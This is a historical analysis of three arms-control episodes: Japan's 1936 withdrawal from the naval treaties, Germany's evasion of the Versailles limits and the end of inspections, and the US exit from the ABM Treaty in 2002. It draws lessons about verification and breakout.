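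### The notice, the walkout and the treaty of 1936

Tokyo first asked the other powers to join it in giving notice to end the treaty, and all of them declined. Ambassador Saito delivered Japan's own notice with a note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, in which he described his government's policy as "the discontinuance of the ratio system". He denied that Japan meant to build up its navy and said it wanted a new agreement that was "just, fair and adequate". Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, replied publicly the same day. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* (Hull, 1934), he said that every nation has a claim to equal security, but that nations with "varying and different defensive needs" have no claim to equal fleets.

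Japan gave notice two days before the deadline for ending the treaty at the earliest permitted date. Hull pointed out that the limits would still bind everyone until the end of 1936, though some later accounts wrongly say that Japan became free to build without limits in 1934. The U.S. Department of State's *Retention of naval tonnage*, a list of diplomatic papers, includes messages sent as late as August 1936 about surplus ships that the United States, Britain and Japan were keeping under the London treaty. The Washington treaty was in force for thirteen years and four months. The Japanese navy prepared for its end, and its 1931 and 1934 programmes included many ships it planned to complete in 1937.

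The conference that Article XXIII required opened in London in December 1935. The Japanese delegates repeated their demand for a common upper limit and walked out on 15 January 1936. Neither Roosevelt nor the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, had put much personal effort into the talks, and the *Washington Post* found "no cause for excitement" in the result. Japan's finance minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, had said he would resist higher naval spending even without a treaty, but rebel soldiers killed him on 26 February, as The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* recounts.

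Britain, the United States and France signed a much weaker treaty in March 1936, which limited the size and guns of individual ships but not the number of ships. An escalator clause allowed the parties to exceed those limits if a country outside the treaty did. They used it in 1938 to raise the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 to 45,000 tons, after Japan refused to say what it was building. Britain had also made a separate naval agreement with Germany in 1935. It gave up what remained of the 1936 treaty in 1939, the year war broke out in Europe.

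### Why Japan left

Fatton (2017) argues in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System* that leaving was rational for Japan's navy as an institution, because its job was to prepare for war and by the mid-1930s the limits endangered that task. He blames the government for letting the navy's view decide national policy when it should have put diplomacy first. In a book on the same subject, Fatton adds that the navy persuaded policymakers that the United States was inherently hostile. Meiji University's *Workshop with Dr. Lionel Fatton* (2017) summarises the government's decision as an overreaction to a limited American threat.

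The figures partly support Fatton, since Japan did face a falling ratio if it stayed in the treaty. But the navy also had to consider what the Americans would do once the treaty no longer restrained them, and its reasoning on that point looks poor. Kato Tomosaburo had accepted the limits because an unlimited race would leave Japan further behind, and nothing had changed in American industry by 1934 to make him wrong.

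His successors seem to have decided that the United States would not use its industry. Two days before Japan gave notice, Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, reported that Japanese policy assumed "the United States would never build up to treaty strength" (*The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, 1934). He cited the record of the two previous American administrations, the apparent strength of American pacifists and the depression. Maurer and Maurer also conclude that Japanese naval leaders were betting on a lack of American political will. However, Grew wrongly predicted in the same dispatch that Japan would compromise once the Americans proved they were serious.

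This explanation is hard to reconcile with the idea that Japan left because it feared American building. Grew noticed the same contradiction in the Japanese press, which claimed both that Japan could not defend itself without equality and that its navy could easily beat the American one. The admirals may have feared that Congress would slowly build up to the treaty limit but doubted that it would ever go far beyond it. In that case leaving would make sense, because Japan could then match a modest American programme.

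American officials were just as confident. They believed they could outbuild Japan, Hall writes, and preferred no treaty to a worse ratio. Grew pointed out that the Japanese army and navy already took about 47 per cent of the budget, and that the national debt would soon nearly equal a year's national income. He could not see how Japan would pay for a naval race. Each side expected the other to give way, so neither saw much reason to make concessions. In Powell's terms, the two sides disagreed about their relative strength.

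The savings from a treaty had also come to matter less, so governments had less to gain from avoiding an arms race. Dingman notes that in the 1920s political leaders thought cutting military budgets would help the economy. By the mid-1930s many believed the reverse, and building warships had become a way to create jobs.

The conflict over China helps explain why the Western powers refused to offer Japan better terms. Stanley Hornbeck, who ran the State Department's Far Eastern division, saw "no reason" to sign anything that made Japan relatively stronger. After Japan seized Manchuria, a larger Japanese navy could shield further conquests on the mainland. In 1934 a Japanese ambassador proposed that the United States and Japan recognise each other's half of the Pacific, which Washington would not consider. American officials had grounds to fear that one concession would make the next demand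 harder to resist. British ministers explored a non-aggression pact with Japan, but the Foreign Office thought Japan would never agree to the guarantees for China it needed.

The revolt inside the navy that Asada describes explains the timing better than the other explanations. In both 1930 and 1934, the United States had far more industry than Japan and wanted a ratio that gave Japan the smaller navy. Matsudaira was also at the talks in both years. In 1930 the civilians and the Treaty Faction could still impose a compromise, but by 1934 the Fleet Faction had removed the officers who might have accepted one. The Fleet Faction had opposed the ratio since 1922, so American building in 1933 and 1934 cannot have been the origin of its policy, though it gave the faction a powerful argument.

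Oh argues that the faction won because the depression broke a consensus among Japan's leaders that standing among the great powers was worth accepting a smaller navy. He doesn't think racial insult was enough to drive Japan out. Western governments rejected a Japanese proposal on racial equality in 1919, and Congress banned Japanese immigration in 1924, yet Japan stayed in the treaty. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because no country could leave the treaty before the end of 1936. Japan's decision to sign in London in 1930 is better evidence, since it could have refused. In November 1934 Matsudaira told the American delegate that the immigration law was the real source of Japanese hostility to the ratio, but Roosevelt dismissed this as a smoke screen.

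Verification had little to do with the collapse. The cheating on cruisers did not cause the dispute, and in the last talks Matsudaira was willing to negotiate about keeping the rules on advance notice of new ships.

### Did the limits handicap the states that kept them?

The American naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison argued after the Second World War that the treaties had left the United States unprepared, a charge that opponents of AI treaties now repeat. Hall partly agrees, writing that after 1931 the limits restrained the Western powers but not Japan.

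For most types of ship, the American figures do not support this. The United States was 157,280 tons under its limit, so it could have built much more without breaking it. Krepon notes that even in 1936, American plans did not aim to reach the permitted strength before 1942. Henry Stimson, who had led the American delegation to London in 1930, later blamed "Congress and the President, supported by the public" for the lack of ships. He was defending his own treaty, but the unused tonnage supports his claim.

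The treaties may still have discouraged building indirectly. Britain and the United States kept expecting the next conference to lower the limits, so new ships looked like a waste of money. The British Treasury used each coming conference as an argument against naval spending. With few orders, British shipyards closed or turned to merchant ships, and the country's capacity to make naval guns and armour shrank until one company, Vickers-Armstrong, supplied almost everything. It is hard to say how much of this the treaties caused, because British planners also assumed until 1932 that no major war would come for ten years, and the depression would have limited naval spending anyway.

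The limits did bind on battleships and Pacific bases. The navies kept their battleships at treaty levels and built almost no new ones. The freeze on fortifications left Guam and the Philippines exposed to Japanese attack, which was Morison's strongest complaint. Congress might not have paid to fortify them anyway, since it would not pay for the ships the treaties allowed. According to Dingman, the lack of forward bases also had a benefit. American officers had to work out how to fight across the Pacific from a distance, and they put more effort into aircraft carriers and long-range submarines, both of which proved vital in the war.

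### Did leaving improve Japan's position?

Maurer and Maurer write that Roosevelt held back after Japan walked out of the naval talks, hoping that American restraint would persuade it to return. Japan meanwhile built in secret and gained a head start that lasted a few years. It laid down the *Yamato* class, the largest battleships ever built, although Dingman considers them a waste of money that the navy needed for intelligence and for defence against submarines.

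American policy changed in May 1938, when Congress raised the authorised strength of the navy by about a fifth. The Two-Ocean Navy Act of July 1940 authorised another 1,325,000 tons of warships, far more than Japan could match. That was about two and a half times the American capital-ship quota of 1922, though the new figure also included smaller ships.

Japan's invasion of the rest of China in 1937 and Germany's defeat of France just weeks before the 1940 act also contributed to this expansion. These events might have led the United States to leave the treaty even if Japan had stayed. But while the limits lasted, they restrained the one country that could outbuild Japan's navy several times over. By ending them, Japan gave up a guaranteed 60 to 70 per cent of American naval strength and entered a race in which that ratio was likely to fall much lower.

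By 1941 Japanese leaders could see this coming. Maurer and Maurer describe the attack on Pearl Harbor that December as an attempt to use Japan's lead before American construction erased it. The American oil embargo that summer had made waiting even worse for Japan. This fits Powell's account of a declining state that fights while it is still ahead. However, the steep decline came after the treaty had ended, and Japan's decision to leave had helped cause it.

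## How did Germany rearm despite the Treaty of Versailles?

The Allies imposed arms limits on Germany in the Treaty of Versailles of 1919. Unlike Japan, which negotiated and signed its naval limits and gave two years' notice before leaving the treaty, Germany had no say in its limits and no lawful way out of them. German officers began to evade them almost at once. Hitler openly repudiated most of them in March 1935, and a year later he sent troops into the Rhineland, which the treaty had demilitarised. Although the Allies knew about most of the serious violations at the time, and Britain and France each had a larger army than Germany until 1935, they let Germany break the limits.

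### How the Allies chose the limits

The treaty cut the German army to 100,000 volunteers and abolished its general staff, the body of officers that planned for war. It also banned conscription, tanks, poison gas, submarines and an air force. The navy could keep six old battleships, six light cruisers and 24 smaller warships, and no new armoured ship could exceed 10,000 tons. Germany could not keep troops or fortifications west of the Rhine or within 50 kilometres of its eastern bank, and none of the treaty's limits on its military had an end date.

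*From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner, 1992) traces the treaty's limit of 100,000 men in the German army to a trade between Britain and France. Britain insisted on a volunteer army, and both governments thought that any rule they set for Germany might become a precedent at home. France agreed in return for a far smaller German army than the 400,000 men the Allies had first considered. Germany was left with a professional army whose soldiers enlisted for twelve years. General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded it from 1920 to 1926, trained it as the core of a larger army. Marshal Foch of France had also wanted the Allies to control German military spending, but the treaty did not cover it.

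The Allies presented German disarmament as the first step towards limits for every country. When the German delegation objected to the terms, the Allies promised to open negotiations on general disarmament immediately. No general agreement followed, which gave Germany a grievance that many people in Britain came to share.

### What the inspectors found and destroyed

The Allies set up three control commissions, for the army, the navy and aviation. Article 205 of the treaty, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*, let their inspectors go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked. Germany paid the commissions' costs, about 29 million gold marks in all. The Germans had to destroy the weapons themselves, while the inspectors took delivery and checked the work.

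The largest inspection body, the Inter-Allied Military Control Commission, had 337 officers and about 700 other soldiers, according to its French president, General Nollet. Burns and Urquidi (1968), in *Disarmament in Perspective*, a study for the American arms control agency, judge that this was too few. Even so, the inspectors carried out 33,381 inspections in about 39 months of work, or roughly 28 a day, according to Tanner.

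In July 1922 a British minister gave parliament the commission's latest figures for destroyed weapons and said the commission thought only a "negligible number" of guns and rifles might still be hidden (Hansard, 1922). In February 1927, a month after the inspectors had left, General Wilhelm Heye, Seeckt's successor, gave the German cabinet a secret count of the army's illegal stocks.

| Weapon | Destroyed by July 1922 | Illegal stocks in February 1927 |
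|---|---|---|
| Guns (the 1922 figure includes loose barrels) | 33,410 | 675 |
| Machine guns | 87,351 | 12,000 |
| Rifles and carbines | 4,369,330 | 350,000 |

The commission was nearly right about artillery but wrong about rifles, since there were enough hidden rifles to arm the legal army more than three times over. Heye did not separate old stocks from later production and imports, so some of these weapons may have been new. He also told the cabinet that the army had only enough ammunition for one day of battle.

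The inspectors' worst handicap was that they started late. The treaty came into force in January 1920, more than six months after Germany signed it. By then most of the old army had gone home, and hundreds of thousands of weapons had passed to civilians. Nobody had counted what Germany possessed at the armistice, so however much the inspectors destroyed, they could never know how much was left. They also had to decide for themselves what counted as war material. General Bingham, who ran the armaments section, complained that factories used practically the same machinery to make sporting and military rifles.

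Some German officials also obstructed the inspectors. Liaison officers who were supposed to accompany them failed to appear, or warned that a crowd might attack. In one factory in Saxony the inspectors found 600 hidden gun barrels. They began paying informers up to 2.5 per cent of the value of any finds, with money that Germany had to provide. Crowds stoned Allied cars in Ingolstadt and Passau in 1922, though Bingham thought such incidents unusual and said the work had otherwise gone smoothly. In *German disarmament after World War I* (2006), the historian Richard Shuster treats the hostility of ordinary Germans and the Allies' conflicting aims as central problems.

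### Why the inspectors left in 1927

Inspections almost stopped in January 1923, when French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, because Germany had fallen behind on reparations. The German government refused to work with French or Belgian inspectors, and the British would not inspect without them. After long negotiations, the commission made more than 2,000 visits in a general inspection between September 1924 and January 1925.

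Tanner reports that the inspectors found compliance in 95 per cent of cases. The violations included a revived general staff, illegal short-term recruits, unconverted arms factories and police organised into military-style units. The Allies responded by keeping their troops around Cologne, which they were due to leave that January under the treaty. They also published the findings, and in New Zealand the Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925) reported the charges of secret arms and illegal training.

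The pressure had some effect. In October 1925 the arms company Krupp began to demolish its gun-making plants, and even Foch's military committee acknowledged that Germany was making "genuine efforts". But that autumn Germany, France, Britain and other powers negotiated the Locarno treaties, in which Germany accepted its western borders. The British and French governments now cared more about good relations with Germany than about the remaining violations. They ended the occupation of Cologne by the end of January 1926 with several disputes unsettled, and Germany joined the League of Nations in September.

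On 3 December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* revealed that the German army was working secretly with the Soviet Union. Eight days later the Allies announced they would withdraw the inspectors anyway. Brigadier Morgan, a British member of the inspection commission, described this as a concession made in return for the Locarno treaties. The commission closed on 31 January 1927, and its final report said that Germany "has never disarmed, has never had the intention of disarming".

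The League could still order investigations by majority vote, but it never did. Foch's committee kept sending complaints to the Conference of Ambassadors, the Allied body in Paris that supervised the treaty. British representatives there replied that only the League now had authority to act. The conference was dissolved in 1931.

### How the evasions worked

Seeckt kept the general staff's functions alive by spreading them among other offices, chiefly the plainly named Truppenamt, or Troop Office. Historians disagree about whether this was illegal, since an army of any size needs someone to plan its operations. The disguise was only partly successful, and the army was extremely short of trained staff officers when Hitler later expanded it.

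The army built up reserves by discharging men early and replacing them, so that more men passed through training than the treaty was meant to allow. In 1925 the inspectors estimated that the army had at least 180,000 men. It also drew on veterans' leagues, about 45,000 border guards in the east, and the "Black Reichswehr", a force of 20,000 to 80,000 men posing as labour troops. The government disbanded the Black Reichswehr in 1923 after its commander attempted a coup. From 1925 the army planned to mobilise 21 divisions, about 300,000 men, but its ordnance office considered this unrealistic because there were too few weapons.

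Inspectors could not operate in the Soviet Union. Germany restored relations with the Soviets at Rapallo in April 1922, and German companies soon began moving forbidden production to Soviet territory. Most of these ventures lost money, including a large aircraft factory that Junkers ran outside Moscow. The company's owner leaked details to members of the German parliament, which led to the *Manchester Guardian* story and brought down the German government.

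The scandal did not end the partnership. In War on the Rocks' *Sowing the Wind*, the historian Ian Johnson describes the shared bases that expanded after it:

- At Lipetsk, south-east of Moscow, the German army took over an airfield in 1925. Nearly 1,000 German pilots, observers, mechanics and engineers lived there at one time or another, and every German aircraft manufacturer sent prototypes for testing.
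- At Kazan, in a tank school known as Kama, German and Soviet officers trained together. Krupp, Daimler and M.A.N. tested designs there that led to most of the tanks Germany used in the Second World War.
- At Tomka, near Samara, scientists of both countries experimented with poison gas. The results helped to convince German commanders that gas did not suit the fast-moving warfare they were planning.

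According to Burns and Urquidi, Germany had trained only about 120 fighter pilots at Lipetsk by 1933, when Hitler ended the cooperation. But the bases also provided the army with instructors and tested weapon designs, which take longer to acquire than recruits.

The German navy developed submarines through a Dutch company, the Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw, which Krupp set up in 1922 with its own naval designers and a subsidy from the navy. Germany's first 24 new submarines were based on several 250-ton prototypes built in Finland, and two larger ones on a 750-ton boat built at Cadiz in Spain. German officials argued that work by private firms in other countries did not break the treaty, and Burns and Urquidi think they may have been right about the letter of it.

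Civil aviation gave similar cover at home. A company backed by the defence ministry set up ten flying schools where army officers could keep up their skills. The national airline, Lufthansa, tested aircraft and ran a flight school that apparently also trained military pilots. After 1925 the army budgeted nearly ten million marks for flying, about a fifth of it for Lipetsk.

Germany could hide its military spending because the Allies had never limited or inspected it. Seeckt's staff paid for much of the Soviet programme from "black funds", money concealed from the government. Johnson believes that the civilian government knew little about that programme. But Burns and Urquidi cite research which found that leading members of every cabinet in the 1920s knew at least generally about the treaty evasions and sometimes supported them.

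Some of the most useful work broke no rule. The treaty capped new armoured ships at 10,000 tons but did not limit the size of their guns. From 1928 German designers used welded hulls and diesel engines to fit six 11-inch guns into a ship that officially weighed 10,000 tons, while the Washington treaty limited other navies' cruisers to 8-inch guns. Rivals called these ships "pocket battleships". Germany built only three, and fewer cruisers and destroyers than Versailles allowed, mostly for lack of money.

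### What Allied intelligence knew

After 1927 the Allies relied on military attachés, spies and published information to monitor Germany. Foch's committee found evidence of forbidden aircraft in a manufacturer's sales catalogue. In January 1930 General Milne, the head of the British army, reported that the German defence ministry's telephone directory had a section headed "Generalstab" (general staff), with four departments. He also listed illegal recruiting, training with forbidden weapons, and arms work in Sweden, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Finland.

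Two years later the British attaché in Berlin, Colonel Marshall-Cornwall, described an anti-tank gun with a wooden barrel on a real steel carriage. He noted that if the army secretly stored proper barrels, it could equip every unit within hours. He did not think Germany was dangerous yet, but he wrote that the danger was "throwing its shadow ahead".

French intelligence was also good at first. In October 1933 General Gamelin, one of France's most senior officers, told the British attaché in Paris that the German army had about 140,000 men. His figure falls between two later reconstructions for that autumn, 110,000 and 160,000.

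Burns and Urquidi conclude from captured German documents that the inspectors missed no important violation, and that ordinary intelligence was as reliable as inspection. That seems too generous, because the inspectors did not find Germany's programme in the Soviet Union, which had been under way for at least four years when a leak exposed it. Johnson argues that Western leaders never understood how much German engineers had learned from it, and so underestimated German technology in the crises of the late 1930s.

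But they overestimated German numbers. In February 1934 Marshal Pétain told the French government that Germany had 840,000 trained soldiers, including the Nazi party's paramilitaries. Most of these men had only weekend training and small arms.

German deception also changed over time. The CIA's *Long Term Deception* describes how Barton Whaley, a scholar of deception, divided the interwar years into three phases, each with different German aims and methods of deceiving rivals. By 1935 Hitler had stopped hiding German strength and begun to exaggerate it. An analyst who had correctly learned to assume that Germany was hiding weapons would then have been inclined to believe exaggerated claims.

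### From secret to open rearmament

Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, but the pace of rearmament changed little for about a year. In October he withdrew Germany from the Geneva disarmament conference, which had begun in 1932, and announced that it would leave the League of Nations. Late that year he ordered the army to triple to 300,000 men in 21 divisions, the force it had planned since 1925. The expansion took about eighteen months because the army was short of weapons and trained men.

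One particular reason Hitler rearmed discreetly at first was the Saar, a coal region on the French border. The League of Nations governed it, and its people were due to vote in January 1935 on whether to rejoin Germany. The Germans feared that a flagrant violation of the treaty before the vote would give France a reason to occupy the region. Germany regained the Saar on 1 March. On 9 March Hitler announced that Germany had an air force, and on 16 March he announced conscription and an army of 36 divisions, or about 550,000 men.

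Three months later Britain gave up the naval limits in the Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 18 June 1935, which fixed the German fleet at 35 per cent of the strength of the British Commonwealth's navies in each class of ship. The U.S. State Department's *Section II.—Naval clauses* records an exception for submarines, which could reach 45 per cent and, after notice and discussions, more. Versailles had allowed Germany none. Germany had already ordered two battleships, officially of 26,000 tons each, and early in 1935 Hitler had approved the assembly of twelve submarines. By signing the agreement, Britain accepted these ships after the fact.

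Britain signed the Anglo-German Naval Agreement in June 1935 because Germany was going to build warships anyway, and the agreement would at least limit its fleet to 35 per cent of British tonnage. In 1934 the Foreign Office had considered a similar bargain, legalising Germany's illegal weapons in return for temporary limits on them. But the agreement rewarded Germany for repudiating the military limits in the Treaty of Versailles three months earlier. It also weakened any French case for punishing the other violations, since France's main ally had just accepted one. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939.

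In March 1936 German troops entered the Rhineland. This broke the Treaty of Versailles and also the Locarno treaties, which Germany had signed freely. Britain and France protested but did not use force.

### Why the Allies did not respond

Joint pressure had worked before. In May 1921 the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr unless Germany accepted their demands on disarmament and reparations, and by that autumn Germany had carried out most of the military terms.

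Allied unity was already fragile. The American Senate refused to ratify the treaty, so the United States sent no inspectors. At a conference in San Remo in April 1920, the British and Italian prime ministers argued that the German government was trying to comply but could not control the country. The French premier, Alexandre Millerand, believed that it was cheating. The Allies had reason to be patient if Germany was trying to comply, and to impose sanctions if it was cheating. Further reports of violations could not settle the dispute, because the two sides agreed on most of the facts. From 1923 the control commission could act only by unanimous vote, which gave British officers a veto.

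The treaty was also hard to enforce. The Allies' main sanction was to occupy German territory, or to stay there longer than the treaty provided. The occupation of the Ruhr had divided the Allies and halted inspections for most of two years. After the last Allied troops left the Rhineland in 1930, any new occupation would have required an invasion. Most violations, such as flying clubs and wooden guns, looked trivial by comparison, and no government was willing to invade over them.

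Many British officials had come to think the limits were unjust. Milne called the treaty a "dictate", and Marshall-Cornwall wrote that "petty restrictions engender petty evasions". In 1929 France had over 350,000 soldiers in Europe, and Poland over 250,000. A German army of 100,000 could not have defended the country against both, so British observers found it easy to see the evasions as self-defence. The Allies' failure to disarm strengthened this argument. Tanner thinks that failure did more to undo the peace settlement than the harshness of the terms did.

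The handling of a French file on German rearmament is the clearest example of a violation that was detected but not answered. France sent the file to London for comment on 4 August 1933. The British War Office agreed with about 90 per cent of it, but for months the Foreign Office would not reply, because it feared that an accusation would wreck the disarmament conference. Germany left the conference in October, and the British still refused. In December the foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, explained that Britain's information came from secret sources and could not serve as public proof. When France prepared to take the matter to the League alone, London warned in January 1934 that this would cause "a direct conflict between our two countries". France apparently dropped the plan.

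Simon's point about proof was partly an excuse, but when the Allies lost their inspectors in 1927, they did lose a source of evidence that a government could show to the world. Attachés and spies could seldom provide such evidence without exposing their sources.

Fear of war grew as French estimates of German strength rose. A government that believed it faced 840,000 trained Germans would expect a long war, even when a limited occupation might have been enough. Burns and Urquidi think that even in March 1936 the French did not realise how much stronger their army was than Germany's.

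In 1933 and 1934 France was in roughly the position of Powell's declining state, and General Weygand, the head of its army, wanted to give Germany a "fessée", or spanking, while France was still stronger. France held back, probably because it expected to have to act without Britain and carry the whole burden. The military balance turned against France largely after the Allies had decided not to enforce the treaty's limits, so the shift was more a result of the treaty's collapse than its cause. Germany's larger population and industry had always made such a shift likely once enforcement stopped.

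### Did disarmament fail from the start?

Johnson thinks the limits failed early. He argues that Germany's work in the Soviet Union let it keep pace with foreign technology at a fraction of the usual cost, and that Hitler could not have launched his wars without that work. The inspectors' final report supports his view of German intentions.

Burns and Urquidi argue that the Allies had largely disarmed Germany by the late 1920s but lost this gain by failing to enforce the treaty afterwards. In 1928 the German army's suppliers could make fewer than 100 million cartridges a month, and its plan for 21 divisions required 250 million. In 1931 the army had 70 military aircraft and about ten tanks. As late as March 1933 it reported that it had ammunition for only fourteen days of war with Poland. Berenice Carroll, whose research on German mobilisation plans Burns and Urquidi draw on, found that rearmament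 did not speed up much after the inspectors left. Germany still risked detection and sanctions, and after 1929 the depression left little money for weapons.

The second reading fits the evidence better. Johnson is right that Germany preserved its expertise, and this shortened the time it needed to rearm. But the designs would have been of little use without years of open mass production. German factories turned out about 30 aircraft a month in 1933 and 425 a month in 1936. Burns and Urquidi also attribute most of the increase in the army's strength before 1933 to measures the treaty allowed, such as careful selection and training of volunteers.

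The treaty's limits gave the Allies a response window, the time to act between detecting a breakout and the breakout becoming decisive. In late 1933, Hitler ordered the army to triple in size. The army needed about eighteen months to do this, and French intelligence already knew that Germany was working towards 21 divisions. Britain spent the first of those months trying to stop France from presenting its evidence.

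## Why did the United States leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty?

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 openly and lawfully in June 2002, and did not justify its exit by accusing Russia of cheating. Germany and Japan had broken out of limits that stronger powers wanted to keep, but this time the stronger power left even though the weaker one asked it to stay. The treaty barred the United States and Russia from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles, but by 2001 only the United States had the money to try.

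### Why defences looked dangerous

American nuclear strategy in the 1960s relied on being able to destroy an attacker even after a surprise attack. McNamara (1967), in *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara*, called this "assured destruction" and distinguished it from a first-strike capability, the power to destroy the other side's retaliatory weapons before it can use them. A missile defence that would fail against a full attack might still help a country that strikes first, because the defence would face only the enemy weapons that survived the strike.

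Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and its rival builds 200 interceptors. The rival fires two interceptors at each warhead it targets, and each interceptor has an even chance of hitting, so one in four of the targeted warheads gets through. If the country launches all its warheads, the rival can target only 100 of them and destroys 75, so 925 arrive. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 90 per cent of the country's warheads on the ground, only 100 remain for retaliation. The rival can target all of those, so only 25 arrive.

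To make sure 100 warheads still arrive, the country needs 175 to survive the first strike. Since it expects to lose nine in ten to that strike, it must own 1,750. It therefore builds 750 more warheads to offset 200 mediocre interceptors, and the rival faces a larger arsenal than before. University of Toronto Libraries' *U.S. Department of Defense Press Release* quotes McNamara calling this the "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon".

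The example assumes an extraordinarily successful first strike. In 1967 the United States kept most of its 656 submarine-launched missiles hidden at sea, where no surprise attack could reach them. Even 25 warheads could destroy 25 cities, which should deter any sane leader. McNamara answered that planners had to assume the worst plausible case.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed forces, wanted a defence anyway. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, they argued that it would be worth the cost because it would save some lives and protect some retaliatory weapons. McNamara replied that the Soviet Union would add just enough missiles to cancel the benefit, and the United States would have spent billions for nothing.

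### The bargain of 1972

The Nixon administration did not at first accept McNamara's logic. In a May 1969 memo, Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told President Nixon that a ban on missile defences was "probably not in our interest", because it would improve the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate after an American first strike. He suspected that the size of that retaliation would affect a president's resolve in a crisis. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr 2001) includes the memo in its collection of declassified papers.

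Nixon and Kissinger wanted a thin defence, called Safeguard, against accidental launches and the small missile force they expected China to build. They also wanted something to trade for limits on Soviet missiles. In August 1969 the programme survived a Senate vote only because the vice president broke a tie. In April 1970 American negotiators offered to let each side defend only its capital, perhaps expecting a refusal that would help them get more money from Congress. The Soviets showed interest at once. They had already scaled back Moscow's defence, probably because they realised that a determined attack could overwhelm it, according to a CIA analysis that Burr includes.

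By June 1972 Kissinger was defending the limits before Congress on much the same grounds as McNamara had used. The Department of State (1972) explained the main ones to Nixon that month:

- Each country could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, with at most 100 interceptors in each.
- Neither could build a defence of its whole territory, or a "base" for one, such as a network of suitable radars.
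- Neither could develop, test or deploy defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles.
- Neither could convert air-defence missiles to stop long-range missiles, or station missile defences in other countries.

A 1974 protocol cut the number of areas each country could defend from two to one. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. The United States chose to defend a missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota, but shut the site down in 1976, as the Federation of American Scientists notes. For the next quarter of a century it had no defence against long-range missiles, though the treaty allowed it one site.

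The treaty had no end date, but its drafters expected conditions to change. *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1972), hosted by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, provided for amendments and a joint review every five years. It also set up a commission whose tasks included considering "possible changes in the strategic situation".

### From the Soviet collapse to the American notice

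In the 1980s President Reagan wanted space-based defences, and his lawyers reinterpreted the treaty to permit more work on them. The Clinton administration restored the stricter reading in 1993. By then the Soviet Union had dissolved, and the fear of a massive Soviet attack had faded. Wikipedia's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* recounts that Russia took over the Soviet Union's role in the treaty, and that in 1995 the American and Russian presidents agreed that their countries' missile defences must not threaten each other's nuclear forces.

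The United States turned its attention to countries with few missiles. In August 1998 North Korea fired a Taepodong-1 rocket over Japan, weeks after a national commission had warned about the spread of missile technology. *Arms Control: Can Its Future Be Found in Its Past?* (Edelman, 2021), written for the defence think tank CSBA, describes the alarm this caused in Washington. In 1999 Congress passed the National Missile Defense Act, which made it American policy to deploy a defence of the whole country against limited attacks as soon as the technology allowed. The Senate approved it by 97 votes to 3, and Clinton signed it that July.

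The planned system would have had no more than 100 interceptors, the number the treaty permitted at one site. But it was meant to defend the whole country, which the treaty forbade, as Lawrence Freedman explains in *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*. Clinton tried to negotiate an amendment that would allow a small defence clearly unable to stop a Russian attack, but Russia refused. In September 2000, after two failed interceptor tests that year, Clinton left the next president to decide whether to deploy the system.

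The commitment problem helps explain Russia's refusal. A hundred interceptors would not have protected the United States from Russia's thousands of warheads, but the radars and command systems of a small national defence could later guide a much larger one. Russia could not have relied on an American promise to stop at 100, because the next administration might not have wanted to keep it.

George W. Bush took office in 2001 wanting to be rid of the treaty, and his officials admitted that their plans would break it. The Pentagon wanted five missile silos at Fort Greely in Alaska, tests using radars that the treaty did not allow for that purpose, and eventually a laser in space. In November 2001 Burr cited reports that the two governments were close to a deal that would cut their nuclear forces and allow more American tests while keeping the treaty for the time being, but no such deal followed.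 Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, it took effect on 13 June 2002, and construction began at Fort Greely within days.

### Were the events "extraordinary"?

In its note to Russia, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States named the "extraordinary events" that the withdrawal clause required. It said the Soviet Union no longer existed, several states and other groups had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and some states were developing long-range missiles. It also said some of these states and groups had "recently" shown they would use such weapons against the United States, an apparent reference to the 11 September attacks.

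The end of the Soviet Union was extraordinary, but it had made the United States safer. In its note, the United States described the new relationship with Russia as "cooperative rather than adversarial". This was a reason to think the treaty less necessary, but the clause requires a danger to the state that wants to leave.

The September 11 attacks were even weaker evidence, because the hijackers used airliners, which no missile defence could have stopped. Bush argued that the attacks proved some enemies would use missiles if they had them. Terrorists plausibly would, but building a long-range missile takes the resources of a state.

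The spread of missile technology is the strongest of the three grounds because it directly concerned the treaty's subject. In 2001, however, the danger was still a forecast. North Korea first tested a missile of intercontinental range in July 2017, fifteen years after the United States left the treaty. Supporters of the withdrawal can fairly say that the forecast came true and that a defence takes many years to build. But the withdrawal clause requires events that "have jeopardized" a party's interests, which is hard to read as covering a threat so far in the future.

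The United States had already worried about small arsenals in 1969, when Safeguard was meant to stop a small Chinese force. Kissinger's staff decided that this mattered less than a bargain with the Soviet Union, so in 1972 the United States knowingly accepted some vulnerability to third countries in exchange for limits on its main rival. By 2001 it no longer feared that rival much, and the limits no longer seemed worth the vulnerability. Ahlström was right to find the stated reasons unpersuasive as proof of an emergency, but they do reflect a real change in what the United States got from the treaty.

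### Why the stronger party left

Of the three cases so far, this one best fits the pattern of a technological leader outgrowing a limit. The treaty placed the same ban on both parties, but Russia could not have paid for a nationwide defence in 2001, so it gave up almost nothing by complying. It gained a good deal, because the ban restrained the one country that might some day be able to defend itself against Russian missiles. Russia therefore had good reason to keep the treaty but little to offer the United States for staying.

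The technology was not yet ready when Bush gave notice of withdrawal. The prototype interceptor had hit its target in three of five attempts. The United States left to develop and test a defence it hoped to have, and confidence in its future lead influenced the decision more than any working weapon did.

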